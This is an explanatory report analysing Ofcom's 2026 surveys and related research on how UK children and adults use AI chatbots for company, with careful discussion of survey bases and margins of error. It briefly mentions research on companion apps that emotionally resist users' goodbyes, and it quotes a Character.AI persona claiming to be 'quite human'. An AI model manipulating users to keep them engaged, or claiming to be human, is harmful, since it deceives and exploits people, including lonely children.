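# Using AI chatbots for companionship in the UK: what Ofcom's November 2026 research found about children and adults

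## What Ofcom published and why it asked about companionship

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published research on 24 November 2026 that found both children and adults in the UK use AI chatbots for companionship. AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Of the children aged 8 to 17 who use them, 9% said they did so for company or to have someone to talk to, and 53% used one for schoolwork or homework. Both figures appear in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an account of the findings by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish group that teaches online safety to families and schools.

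Ofcom included companionship in the one-sentence summary of its announcement, even though nine per cent is a small minority. On the same morning, it released a separate paper on AI companions, the chatbots that companies build to act as friends or partners.

### The regulator and its two publications

Ofcom regulates phones and broadband, television and radio, the postal service and the use of the radio spectrum. The Online Safety Act 2023 also gave it the job of making online services safer, which in practice means checking that companies have effective systems to protect users from harm. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, told MPs on 20 October that it was now a "multiregulator" and that online safety had brought in 450 new people (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

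Ofcom published the survey results in a news announcement, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The headline figures, roughly eight in ten children and two thirds of adults, are for chatbot use for any purpose, and the line underneath mentions companionship.

The other publication is a discussion paper, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), subtitled "Understanding the emergence of AI companions in the digital age". Ofcom released it with supporting evidence on how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. It belongs to a series on new uses of AI, the risks they may bring and possible ways to address them. An earlier paper, from November 2025, covered AI search. The papers are exploratory and do not set rules for companies.

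Ofcom's announcement relies on what people told it about themselves. Its discussion paper also draws on outside research, including a Harvard Business School working paper on how companion apps respond when a user tries to say goodbye. *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, describes that working paper at some length. The risks covered in Ofcom's discussion paper, such as a child coming to rely on a chatbot's reassurance over many conversations, are separate from the question of how many people seek company from chatbots.

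### Companions and company

The November discussion paper is about AI companions, which are a type of product. The 9% figure, from the other November publication, is about a type of use. It covers children who talk to a chatbot for company, whether or not it is an AI companion.

An AI companion is a chatbot or character that its makers designed to simulate a continuing friendship, romance or other relationship. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) distinguishes companions from general-purpose AI by their purpose, describing them as "designed for attachment, not just engagement". One example is Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or historical characters. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips quotes an exchange from November 2026 in which a user asked the app's Oscar Wilde whether he was human. The character replied that he was "quite human"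 and felt pain, joy and a desire for better champagne. A chatbot on another service, Nastia, answered the same question by saying that it was not quite human but felt very much alive.

Unlike an AI companion, ChatGPT is sold for many tasks. Ofcom's earlier discussion paper on search, *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), gives it as an example of an AI search chatbot. People can still use it for company. A boy who tells ChatGPT about his day on the bus home, because none of his friends are around, is using it for companionship even though he has never used an AI companion. He would be right to tick "for company or someone to talk to" on a questionnaire.

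Emotional support use means asking a chatbot for help with feelings, mental health or relationships, as when a girl asks how to stop panicking before an exam. It overlaps with companionship use, since one long conversation can be both. But survey researchers ask about them separately, and people may well answer yes to one and no to the other. The group Children of the Digital Age gives the invented case of a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with a maths problem, then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The group points out that a child looking for advice may not think of the conversation as companionship. If so, the 9% leaves out some conversations that most adults would regard as personal.

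A child can also enjoy a long chat with a fictional character and count it as company without feeling any attachment to it.

### Who answered, and what the percentages are shares of

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. The adults' survey covered 2,081 people in Great Britain, according to a Bengali-language report by the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24.com (2026). The adults' sample therefore leaves out Northern Ireland, but this will make little difference to UK-wide percentages because Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population.

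Both samples are large enough that, if they were random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points in either direction. The margin would be wider for smaller groups within the sample, such as teenagers.

Ofcom's figures for children have at least two bases, the term survey researchers use for the group a percentage is a share of. The 81% who had used a chatbot in the previous six months are a share of children who use the internet, while the 9% who wanted company are a share of children who use chatbots. Of every 100 children who go online, about 81 have used a chatbot, and roughly seven (9% of 81) have used one for company. A newspaper that wrote "9% of children" would therefore be overstating the figure.

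Children could also give more than one reason for using a chatbot. A girl who uses ChatGPT both for homework and to chat counts in both the 53% and the 9%, so the two figures can't be added together or treated as separate groups of children.

Second-hand reports of the surveys differ on some details. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a short item from a telecoms trade service, gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17. This is probably a mistake, because Children of the Digital Age and bdnews24.com both give it for ages 8 to 17, the range of the whole survey. Telecompaper's summary also puts the children's 81% beside the adults' 64% without stating when the adults answered or how interviewers reached them. Chatbot use has been growing quickly, so if the two surveys were some months apart, that growth could account for part of the difference.

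### What the Online Safety Act covers

A regulator runs surveys like these partly to find out whether its rules are working. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), published in May, combined data from several sources, including a regular tracker survey and passive measurement of what children do online, to follow children's experiences before and after new safety duties came into force. In October, Cheshire told the MPs that the field has "a tonne of anecdotal experience", some of it atrocious, and that he wanted to use Ofcom's research to find out what is happening in the country and to share the numbers. He was talking about online safety as a whole, but his remark applies to chatbots at least as well as to social media.

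With chatbots there is a further difficulty, which is that the Act was not written around them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer from December of that year, sets out three kinds of service that have duties under the Act:

- services on which users share messages, images, videos or other content with one another, such as social media;
- search services, which look through more than one website or database;
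- services that publish pornographic content, including through a chatbot.

The Act covers a chatbot if it meets one of these definitions or is part of a service that does. The Act also treats AI-generated material that a user posts on social media the same way it treats posts written by people.

The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases when it replies, and it cannot generate pornography. The law firm RPC concludes in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) that many standalone chatbots therefore fall outside the Act.

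The Act sorts chatbots by what they are technically able to do, not by how attached people become to them. A general-purpose chatbot that searches the web is likely to come under the rules for search services, even though it wasn't built for companionship. But a companion app with one invented character, no web search, no sexual content and no way to reach other users could fall outside the Act altogether. If a companion on an app like that sends a child a cruel message in a private chat, the Act does not apply until somebody posts the message on social media.

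Ofcom's investigation of Novi, a company that provides an AI character companion service, shows how this works in practice. In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users around the world and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (22 January 2026). Sites that allow pornographic material must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it, and Ofcom opened the case to establish whether Novi had done so. In such cases Ofcom gathers evidence and, if it thinks the company has broken the rules, issues a provisional decision to which the company can respond. If Novi's characters had been unable to produce sexual content, the age-check rules would have given Ofcom no grounds for a case, however much time children spent with the characters.

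Ofcom cannot extend the Act by itself. It says in its explainer that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament, and that it was supporting the government as ministers considered possible changes. On 3 December 2025 the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed in Parliament that the government was exploring how AI chatbots interact with the Act and what further measures might be needed. When an MP asked about chatbots, companions and harmful content for children, a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, referred to that statement in his answer of 23 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Early that year the government said it would look into chatbots in a consultation on children's online safety. Cristina Diciu, reporting for the broadcaster LBC, quoted the department's concern about the "emotionally dependent relationships" that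 young people may form with chatbots, and a spokesperson's statement that increasing numbers were using them as companions.

By the October hearing, Ofcom was also preparing for a ban on social media for children, which Cheshire said would take more resources. He told MPs that Ofcom would not simply give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and that it might ask the government for more powers. His example was a suicide forum, but the point also applies to chatbots.

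Any law aimed at companions would first have to define them. A mid-2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press calls this a "genuinely hard drafting problem" and recommends a June 2026 document from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. The document covers general-purpose AI that is marketed as a companion, assistant or agent and imitates empathy to build a relationship with the user. The commentator chaired the group that wrote it and so has an interest in recommending it, but the problem is real. A definition limited to products sold as friends would miss the boy on the bus with ChatGPT, while one that included every chatbot with a warm manner would cover most of the market. Which mistake is worse depends largely on where people go for company, and a survey that asked only about companion apps could not show that.

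## Children: how many seek company from a chatbot, and how often they use one

About one in 14 UK children aged 8 to 17 who go online has used an AI chatbot for company or to have someone to talk to. Among online children of this age, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and 9% of the child users in Ofcom's November survey had used one for this purpose (0.81 × 0.09 = 7.3%). The share of all children is almost the same, because 99% of this age group go online, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026). The UK has roughly eight million children of these ages, so the national total would be more than half a million.

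### Company beside the other uses

Children mostly use chatbots to find things out. Of those who use one, 54% ask it questions or look into their interests and 53% use it for schoolwork, bdnews24.com reports. The table gives Ofcom's results for child users and the equivalent shares of all online children, calculated from the 81%.

| | Share of children who use chatbots | Share of all online children |
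|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot at least weekly | 82% | 66% |
| Use a chatbot daily | 35% | 28% |
| Use one for questions and interests | 54% | 44% |
| Use one for schoolwork or homework | 53% | 43% |
| Use one for company or someone to talk to | 9% | 7% |

The percentages of child users who cited interests and schoolwork add up to 107, so at least 7% gave both reasons, and the true overlap is surely much larger. A child in the 9% who seek company very likely does homework with the same chatbot. There is no figure for children who use one only for company, but it would probably be tiny.

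The 7% estimate depends on both percentages covering ages 8 to 17, as Children of the Digital Age reports. Ofcom's headline, "Eight in 10 UK children", gives no ages. Telecompaper says the 81% is for ages 11 to 17, but even if that is right, the estimate would hardly change. For example, if only half of children aged 8 to 10 used chatbots, about 72% of those aged 8 to 17 would be users, and the share seeking company would be 6.5% instead of 7.3%.

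Sampling error adds about as much uncertainty. Around 1,600 children in Ofcom's sample used chatbots, so the 9% is about 145 children. In a random sample of that size, the 9% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, which would put the share of online children at roughly 6% to 8%.

It's harder to measure how the children understood the question. In Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026 Summary Report* (2026), a study of 17 children that Ofcom commissioned, most treated ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as more or less interchangeable. Few could explain what AI was. Bailey (a pseudonym), who is 11, described it as "like the internet and stuff". A child who chats to My AI inside Snapchat may not realise that a question about chatbots includes it. Some children may also have been shy about admitting that they wanted company, particularly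 if they thought a parent might see their answers. Both would make the 9% too low, but children who ticked the box after one silly conversation would make it too high.

### How often

Thirty-five per cent of child users talk to a chatbot every day, and 82% do so at least once a week. The other 18% use one less often.

These figures cover chatbot use of every kind, so a daily user may be using one only for homework. News coverage of the survey gives no figures for how often children use chatbots for companionship, so the 9% does not distinguish a child who tried it once from one who does it every night.

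The other figures are little help in working out how often children use chatbots for company. As a rough estimate, if children who had sought company were as likely as other users to use a chatbot daily, about 2.5% of online children would be daily users who had sought company at some point. The real figure could well be higher, because children who enjoy talking to a chatbot presumably use it more often. But even these children might use it for homework on most days and for a chat once a month. Assessing whether children are coming to depend on chatbots would require a separate question about how often they use them for company.

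### Which children

The coverage does not break down the 9% by age, sex, special educational needs, disability or type of household. This is a large gap, since the figure would include both an eight-year-old who talks to a chatbot because it is funny and a lonely 17-year-old who does so at midnight, and the two raise quite different concerns.

Ofcom's May 2026 research found that 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used AI, compared with 56% of all children aged 8 to 17. Its report doesn't give the same breakdown for children who used AI as someone to talk to, so the published figures can't show whether older teenagers do this more.

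A breakdown of about 145 children would be unreliable anyway. If half the child users were girls and half were boys, the gap between the two groups would have to be around three percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A result of 8% for boys and 10% for girls could therefore be due to chance. The uncertainty would be greater still for smaller groups, such as children with special educational needs.

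Younger children come across apps built around AI characters. Billy, a 10-year-old in the Revealing Reality study, had school friends who had started using one called Talkie. His mother wouldn't let him download it, and he thought such apps were "dangerous" and might take over his phone.

### Role play is a different question

Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had role-played with a chatbot, according to bdnews24.com. This includes asking the chatbot to behave like a person and to make decisions. That wording is translated from Bengali, so Ofcom's English may differ slightly.

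It isn't clear whether the one-third figure for role play is a share of all teenagers or only of those who use chatbots. If it covers only users, and teenagers use chatbots at the overall rate of 81%, about 28% of all online teenagers would use them for role play. Either way, role play is several times as common as companionship use, although the two figures cover different ages.

Children role-play with chatbots for reasons other than company, so the role-play figure doesn't show that the 9% figure for companionship is too low. A boy might ask ChatGPT to play a Spanish waiter so that he can practise for an oral exam, and a girl might have it play the villain in a story she is writing. One teenage girl on a panel that Ofcom runs enjoyed an Instagram feature that let her chat to an animal character of her choice, a horse that said "neigh" to her.

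Role-play and seeking company can overlap, as when a teenager talks every evening to a character who plays a devoted boyfriend. But a teenager can also get company from a chatbot without role-play, just by telling it about their day. Ofcom's role-play result shows that treating a chatbot as a character is ordinary among teenagers, but not how many of them go on to form an attachment.

The role-play result doesn't support the bdnews24.com headline that teenagers now rely on chatbots to make decisions. When a chatbot decides something in character, such as whether a knight opens a door, nobody relies on that decision.

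### The 11% from May

Ofcom's May report gave a figure that looks higher than the one announced in November. It found that 11% of AI users aged 8 to 17 had turned to the technology for someone to talk to or "as a friend". The figure came from Ofcom's yearly survey of children and parents, which covers how families use and understand media of all kinds (Ofcom, *Children’s Media Use and Attitudes*, 2026).

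Ofcom's full report twice gives the 11% as a share of children who had used AI. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary Ofcom issued the same day, gives it as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds, which is probably a mistake. Since 56% of children had used AI, 11% of those users is about 6% of all children, or one in 16.

Between the two surveys, the share of child chatbot users who sought company fell from 11% to 9%, while the share of all children who did so rose from about 6% to about 7%. If many children started using chatbots during 2026, mostly for help with homework, the share of users seeking company could fall even as the number of children seeking it rose.

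The surveys are too different to establish a trend. One asked about AI and the other about chatbots. "As a friend" is also a stronger phrase than "for company", and some children who would accept the second might reject the first. Overall use was 56% in the AI survey and 81% in the later chatbot survey, although AI is the broader category and should have produced the larger number if the questions had otherwise been identical and asked at the same date. Either use grew very fast or the wording made a big difference, and it may well have been both. Despite their different questions, both surveys found that around 6% or 7% of children sought company or friendship this way, which gives some reassurance about the estimate.

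### What children describe

Two small studies for Ofcom give some idea of what "company" means in practice, which surveys can't show. Beano Brain's *Children’s Online Insights Panel* (2026) followed 18 children at a time from March 2025 to February 2026. The children kept a three-day diary each month, and most gave a long video interview each quarter. One case study is about Harry, a 13-year-old boy who had increasingly turned to ChatGPT for companionship.

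Harry told the researchers in autumn 2025 that he sometimes used the chatbot "just to speak to if none of my friends want to talk". He shared random thoughts with it, asked it obscure questions and played games with it. In long conversations, it seemed to him to revert to an older version that was worse at reasoning and at adapting to his style. It also kept repeating the same question, which he found "annoying".

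Harry belongs in the 9% and would also belong in the 54%. In the agency's account, he seems to be a boy with friends who uses ChatGPT when they are busy, and he reviews it much as he might review a game. Some children in the 9% may be far more attached, but it would be wrong to assume that all of them are.

Beano Brain chose children who were very active online and warned that they might not represent the average child. Its one case of companionship use therefore can't show what percentage of children use chatbots this way. Others on the panel used chatbots for homework, gym plans or jokes. Petros, 16, preferred Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because he found its answers to stupid questions hilarious.

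The 17 children in Revealing Reality's study were a more mixed group. Researchers visited them at home between November 2025 and January 2026 for interviews that typically lasted two to four hours. Fifteen of the children also kept a media diary for two weeks and then gave a second interview remotely. In the previous year's round, only some children mentioned AI, and just one, a 13-year-old girl, had used a service like Character.AI. This time many used chatbots for schoolwork, personal advice or play.

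In their chapter on AI, the researchers describe nobody who talks to a chatbot for company as plainly as Harry does, but several children come close. Billy is suspicious of character apps, but when he is bored he opens ChatGPT, asks for stories and types random things to see how it will react. Amira, 15, asks Snapchat's My AI personal questions, including whether a pain in her side is serious. An older participant found it embarrassing to ask anyone about blood in their urine, so they asked ChatGPT, which mentioned kidney stones and told them to seek medical advice if the bleeding continued.

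Willow, 13, had once asked ChatGPT for help with a relationship, but couldn't remember whether she was asking someone out or breaking up with them. She thought it would give poor advice because it has no empathy, but she also told the researchers that someone going through something could talk to it "like a fellow human".

Billy might have ticked "company or someone to talk to", but Amira and Willow wanted answers, which is closer to seeking emotional support or health advice. More children therefore probably take something personal to a chatbot than say they use one for company, though Ofcom's figures don't show how many more.

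Children who want company don't necessarily turn to a chatbot. Caleb, who is nine, has two close friends at school and struggles to get on with his other classmates. He uses ChatGPT for tips on making his gaming videos more popular, and he has tried guessing games with it, but he doesn't like playing with robots because they make mistakes. For company he goes to the gaming platform Roblox, where he has more than 150 friends, many of them strangers, because he doesn't want to "feel lonely". In its May report, Ofcom found that 72% of children aged 8 to 17 game online and that 55% of those sometimes play with people they have never met in person. That is about 40% of children that age, more than five times the share who have used a chatbot for company, though many of them presumably play because they enjoy the game.

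## Adults: how many seek company from a chatbot, and who they are

Ofcom said in November that both adults and children turn to chatbots for companionship. But the coverage of its survey gives no adult figure for "company or someone to talk to", the answer that 9% of child users chose. The nearest figure comes from an earlier Ofcom survey, in which 12% of adults who used AI tools said they used them for conversation. That is about 6.5% of all UK adults.

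### Characters and mental health

Press coverage of the November survey gives three results for adults: 64% had recently used a chatbot, 12% had chatted with AI-generated characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes. All three appear in bdnews24.com's report, but Telecompaper gives only the 64% figure.

It is unclear whether the 12% and the 8% are shares of all 2,081 adults or only of those who use chatbots. The Bengali article gives both figures right after the 64% without adding "of these", which suggests they are shares of all adults. But it introduces the children's homework figure the same way, and Children of the Digital Age makes clear that figure is a share of chatbot users. This uncertainty matters more than sampling error, which would be under two percentage points either way in a random sample of this size.

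Neither item measures companionship. Someone who questions an AI Napoleon about Waterloo for entertainment has chatted with a character, and so has someone who says goodnight to the same AI boyfriend every evening. A widower who talks to ChatGPT for company would probably not count, because he is using an ordinary chatbot rather than a character.

The mental health item has a similar problem. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new antidepressant causes headaches wants information, while someone who describes a panic attack to it wants help and perhaps company, but both could truthfully say that they had used a chatbot for mental health purposes. People who are only lonely might well say no, because they don't think of loneliness as a health problem, and so might people who want advice about a row with a sister.

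Some adults will have done both, so if both percentages are based on the same group, between 12% and 20% of that group had done at least one.

Ofcom's statement about adults and companionship is therefore hard to check. It may refer to a result that the press left out. If it refers to the 12% who chatted with characters, "companionship" is a rather strong word for what they were doing.

### Conversation and company in Ofcom's April research

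Ofcom had already used the word "companionship" in the title of *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), published on 2 April, presenting it as one of the year's main findings about adults. The report's figures come from a survey of 7,533 people aged 16 and over across the UK, conducted through online panels and face-to-face interviews from 29 September to 28 November 2025.

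Ofcom found that 54% of adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, including 79% of 16- to 24-year-olds and 74% of 25- to 34-year-olds. Of the adults who used AI, 12% said they used it "for conversational purposes", rising to 19% of users aged 25 to 34. These figures imply that roughly 14% of all 25- to 34-year-olds used AI for conversation, about twice the share among all adults.

It is a coincidence that this 12% matches the 12% who had chatted with characters in the later survey. The questions are different, and the percentages may be of different groups of people.

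In a blog post about the research, *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects that Ofcom "unhelpfully" equates conversation with companionship. The objection is fair, because a person who practises Italian with ChatGPT, or argues with it about the offside rule, is using it for conversation but may not want a companion. Carrigan still thinks the finding deserves wide discussion, and the subtitle of his post describes a "pipeline" from passive use to emotional dependence.

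The best evidence that some of these conversations are for company comes from interviews. Ofcom's Adults' Media Lives study has followed a small group of adults since 2005, interviewing about 20 of them at home for up to 90 minutes at a time. Some now seem to treat AI as if it were a person, often without realising it. Some have asked it for advice on a break-up, and some have used it for company while working from home.

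Using a chatbot for company through the working day is companionship in the plainest sense, whereas asking it about a break-up, which might take five minutes, is emotional support use. Carrigan quotes an interviewee who works remotely with only the dog for company and, apart from the odd call, spends most of the day typing. The interviewee wanted to feel there was "another human at the end of that interaction". This person lacks roughly what a colleague at the next desk would provide, and nothing in the quotation suggests a romance or an invented character.

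A study of about 20 people is too small to show how common any of this is. The participants are also unusual, because more than half have taken part for at least 15 years and so must be over 30. The study probably includes few people in their early twenties, who are among the heaviest users of AI.

The 54% from April and the 64% from November do not form a trend, partly because "AI tools" is a wider term than "chatbots". Someone who makes a birthday card with an image generator has used an AI tool but may never have used a chatbot. The April survey also covered the whole UK and included face-to-face interviews, while the November figure is for Great Britain.

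In its strategic approach to AI for 2026/27, Ofcom describes the 54% as a rapid increase from 31% in 2024. But it changed its survey methods in between and warns that this year's trends are only indicative. The new methods probably don't explain all of the 23-point rise, so adult use almost certainly did grow fast. These figures don't show whether companionship use grew too.

### The Oxford survey

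A survey by the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, has more detail on what adults talk to chatbots about. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) questioned 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025 and published the results in July 2026. Large language models are the technology behind chatbots, but the researchers used the term "AI chatbots" in the questionnaire. They told people not to count voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

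Participants who had used chatbots more than once or twice said how much they used them for each of five purposes. The wording of the three more personal items was roughly as follows:

- "personal and emotional support", with the examples of talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions;
- "deep and meaningful conversations", such as exchanging thoughts on religion and morality, or discussing politics or music;
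- "role-play and character-based interactions", such as chatting with AI companions or acting out fictional scenarios.

The table gives the answers of regular users, meaning people who used a chatbot at least once a week.

| Purpose | Very often | Occasionally | Very rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 64% | 27% | 5% | 3% |
| Collaboration and planning | 36% | 39% | 16% | 8% |
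| Personal and emotional support | 12% | 19% | 24% | 45% |
| Deep and meaningful conversations | 8% | 17% | 23% | 52% |
| Role play and characters | 5% | 9% | 17% | 69% |

Enock and Margetts combine the first two columns, which gives 31% of regular users seeking emotional support at least occasionally, including 12% who did so very often. On the same basis, 25% had deep conversations and 14% did role play. Counting "very rarely" as well would raise the figure for emotional support to 55%, so a survey with a yes-or-no question could get a much higher number from the same people.

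These items still don't measure whether people seek company from a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to move house counts towards the 31% for help with an important decision. Someone who discusses a new album with it might count towards the 25%, although few people would call that deep. Someone who chats about nothing in particular, as lonely people often do, has no obvious item to choose.

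A bigger weakness is that Enock and Margetts recruited their sample through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for paid studies. The sample matched the UK population by age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Ninety-three per cent had used a chatbot at least once, whereas Ofcom found in the same autumn that only 54% of adults used AI tools of any kind.

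Enock and Margetts accept that the overall rates of use they found are unlikely to hold for the whole population. They present the survey as evidence of how people who use chatbots tend to use them, which is fair. The 31% therefore should not appear in a headline as a share of UK adults.

Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which found that 35% of the UK public used generative AI at least weekly. If those people behave like the regular users on Prolific, roughly 11% of UK adults seek emotional support from a chatbot at least occasionally, 9% have deep conversations with one and 5% use one for role play. The real shares could be lower, since people who enjoy computers enough to join Prolific may also be more willing to confide in a chatbot.

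The title of the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), implies a rise over time, but the survey took place only once. The report describes the results as a baseline for measuring later changes.

### Age and sex

Younger adults are more likely to use a chatbot in every way that Enock and Margetts asked about. In their statistical model, which holds sex, education and political views constant, the odds that a regular user seeks emotional support fall by 26% with each extra decade of age. The odds of deep conversation fall by 16%, and those of role play by 23%. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

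This adds up to a large gap over several decades. If 45% of 25-year-old regular users sought emotional support, the model would predict a share of about 25% among otherwise similar 55-year-olds. The decline is smaller for deep conversation, where a share of 33% at age 25 would fall to about 23% at 55. The gap among all adults will be wider, because fewer older people use chatbots regularly.

Ofcom's April figures also show above-average conversational use among 25- to 34-year-olds. The Oxford model can't show whether use peaks in that age group, because it assumes that use falls steadily with age.

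Men's odds of seeking emotional support from a chatbot are 32% lower than those of everyone else in the sample, nearly all of whom are women. Among regular chatbot users, if 35% of women sought support, about 27% of men would, though sampling error means the figure for men could be from 22% to 32%. Men's odds of using chatbots for role play are 51% higher. Enock and Margetts found no clear difference between the sexes in deep conversation.

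Adults who confide in a chatbot are somewhat more likely to be women, while those who talk to a character are somewhat more likely to be men. A survey that asked only about characters would probably overstate the share of men among adults who use chatbots for companionship.

People with degrees were considerably more likely to use chatbots for practical tasks and planning, but education made no clear difference to any of the three personal uses. Having too many graduates in the sample should therefore not distort the personal figures much. Right-wing users were only very slightly more likely to do role play.

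The models fit the data poorly, so someone's age, sex, education and politics only weakly predict whether they confide in a chatbot. The models do not include whether people live alone or feel lonely, and either could easily matter more.

### How many adults have tried an AI companion

Enock and Margetts also asked whether people had ever used an AI companion, and gave Replika and Character.AI as examples of where to find one. Twenty per cent of the whole sample had used one.

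Of those who had tried a companion, 31% had used one only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly, including 8% who used one daily. About 9% of the whole sample therefore used one at least weekly, and under 2%, or around 30 people, used one daily. These shares are all likely to be too high for the UK as a whole, for the same reason that the overall rates of chatbot use are.

Among people in the sample who had used any chatbot, 22% had tried a companion. This weakly suggests that Ofcom's November figure of 12% for chatting with AI-generated characters is a share of all adults, because it would then equal 19% of chatbot users, which is close to 22%. But the similarity could be accidental, because the Oxford question covered any past use and Prolific's volunteers may be keener than most people to try new apps.

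Among regular users of any chatbot, not just companion apps, 45% said their interactions felt slightly human-like, 36% moderately so and 5% completely, while 12% said "not at all". When Enock and Margetts asked part of the sample about advice on personal relationships, 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 90% who trusted friends and family.

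## How the children's figures compare with the adults'

A larger share of children than adults use chatbots, but among those who use AI, the two groups look about equally likely to use it for company. In Ofcom's November surveys, 81% of online children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot, compared with 64% of adults. The most comparable figures on companionship come from research Ofcom published in April and May. In that research, 11% of children who used AI had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend, and 12% of adults who used AI did so for conversation.

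### Overall use

The 17-point gap in overall use is much too big to be due to chance. If both samples were random, the gap would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the real gap would be between 14 and 20 points.

A more serious worry is that the two groups may have been asked about different periods. Children answered about the previous six months, while bdnews24.com's main account of the adults says only that they had used a chatbot "recently". That probably didn't mean the past week, since the same article opens by saying that both groups had used chatbots "in recent months", and Ofcom is unlikely to have put the two figures side by side in a headline if one covered a week and the other six months. If it did mean the past week, the fair comparison would be with the 66% of online children who use a chatbot at least weekly, and the children's lead would almost vanish.

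The adults may also have answered earlier than the children, when fewer people used chatbots. In autumn 2025, 54% of adults used AI tools, and in the November figures 64% used chatbots. If that whole rise was real growth, it was about one point a month, so a three-month difference in timing would account for roughly three of the 17 points between children and adults.

Adults who never go online could have the opposite effect on the comparison. If Ofcom surveyed adults only online, and one adult in 20 is offline, then 64% of online adults would be about 61% of all adults. The children's figure would barely change, because nearly all children are online.

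Children had hardly any lead over adults in the earlier surveys, where 56% of children and 54% of adults used AI, even though Ofcom interviewed most of the children later. Part of the new gap may therefore come from the change in wording from "AI" to "chatbots".

Young adults also use these tools more than adults overall. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, 79% used AI in autumn 2025. Children therefore probably use AI more than their parents and grandparents do, but may not use it more than students.

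### The closest match on companionship

The earlier pair of surveys is better for comparing companionship because Ofcom ran them in similar ways. Both covered the whole UK and combined online and face-to-face interviews. Ofcom finished interviewing 7,533 adults in November 2025, the month it began interviewing 3,426 children, according to its May report. Both companionship figures are also shares of AI users.

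As shares of everyone in each age group, the figures are 6.2% of children and 6.5% of adults. Among AI users, the one-point difference between 11% and 12% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points if the samples were random. These figures give no sign that companionship use is more common in either group.

The adults' item, "for conversational purposes", is broader than the children's, which weakens the comparison. When Carrigan sketches how people might come to depend on chatbots, conversational use is a separate stage that comes before companionship use. If a third of the adults who used AI for conversation only wanted to argue or practise a language, then 8% of adult AI users were seeking company, and the children's figure would be higher. Adults who talk to a chatbot for company would probably also say they use it for conversation, so the 12% is best read as an upper limit on companionship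 among adult users, at least among those willing to admit to it.

The comparison also depends on the adults' age. About 14% of all 25- to 34-year-olds used AI for conversation, more than twice the 6.2% of children who used it for company. If just 44% of those adult users were looking for company, the two groups would be level. So children could easily be less likely to seek company from AI than 25- to 34-year-olds, while being more likely to do so than adults in general.

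The two surveys also overlap at ages 16 and 17, because Ofcom's adult sample starts at 16 and its children's sample runs to 17. These teenagers make up about a fifth of the children but are too small a part of the adult population to affect its average much.

### What a change of base does

The November figures for children and adults are hard to compare directly. Nine per cent of child users wanted company or someone to talk to, and 12% of adults had chatted with AI-generated characters. One problem is that the 12% could be a share of either chatbot users or all adults.

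If the 12% figure for adults is a share of the 64% who use chatbots, it equals 7.7% of all adults (0.12 × 0.64). If it is a share of all adults, it equals 19% of those who use chatbots (0.12 ÷ 0.64).

| | Share of chatbot users | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Children who sought company | 9% | 7.3% of online children |
| Adults who chatted with characters, if the 12% is of users | 12% | 7.7% of adults |
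| Adults who chatted with characters, if the 12% is of all adults | 19% | 12% of adults |

How children compare with adults depends on whether the 12% figure for adults is a share of chatbot users or of all adults. If it is a share of users, children and adults are almost equally likely to use chatbots for companionship, at 7.3% of all children and 7.7% of all adults. If it is a share of all adults, adult users are twice as likely as child users to do so, at 19% and 9%. The Oxford survey's figures for companion apps weakly suggest that it is a share of all adults, but they don't settle the question.

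### Company and characters

Ranking the 9% against the 12% would be wrong even if Ofcom confirmed the base, because the two figures measure different things. One is about why people talk to a chatbot (for company), and the other is about what they talk to (an AI-generated character). Someone can easily talk to a chatbot for company without using a character, or talk to a character for another reason.

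Figures for the same group can differ a lot depending on the survey item. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a US survey carried out in February, 25% of adults had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Comparing children's use for company with American adults' use for emotional support would show a gap that mostly reflected the choice of item. A three-point gap between company and characters could easily arise the same way.

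Role play is a closer match for the adults' character item. Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had done it, which is close to twice the adult share or more, whichever bases are used. The lower estimate for teenagers is about 28% of those online, compared with at most 12% of adults.

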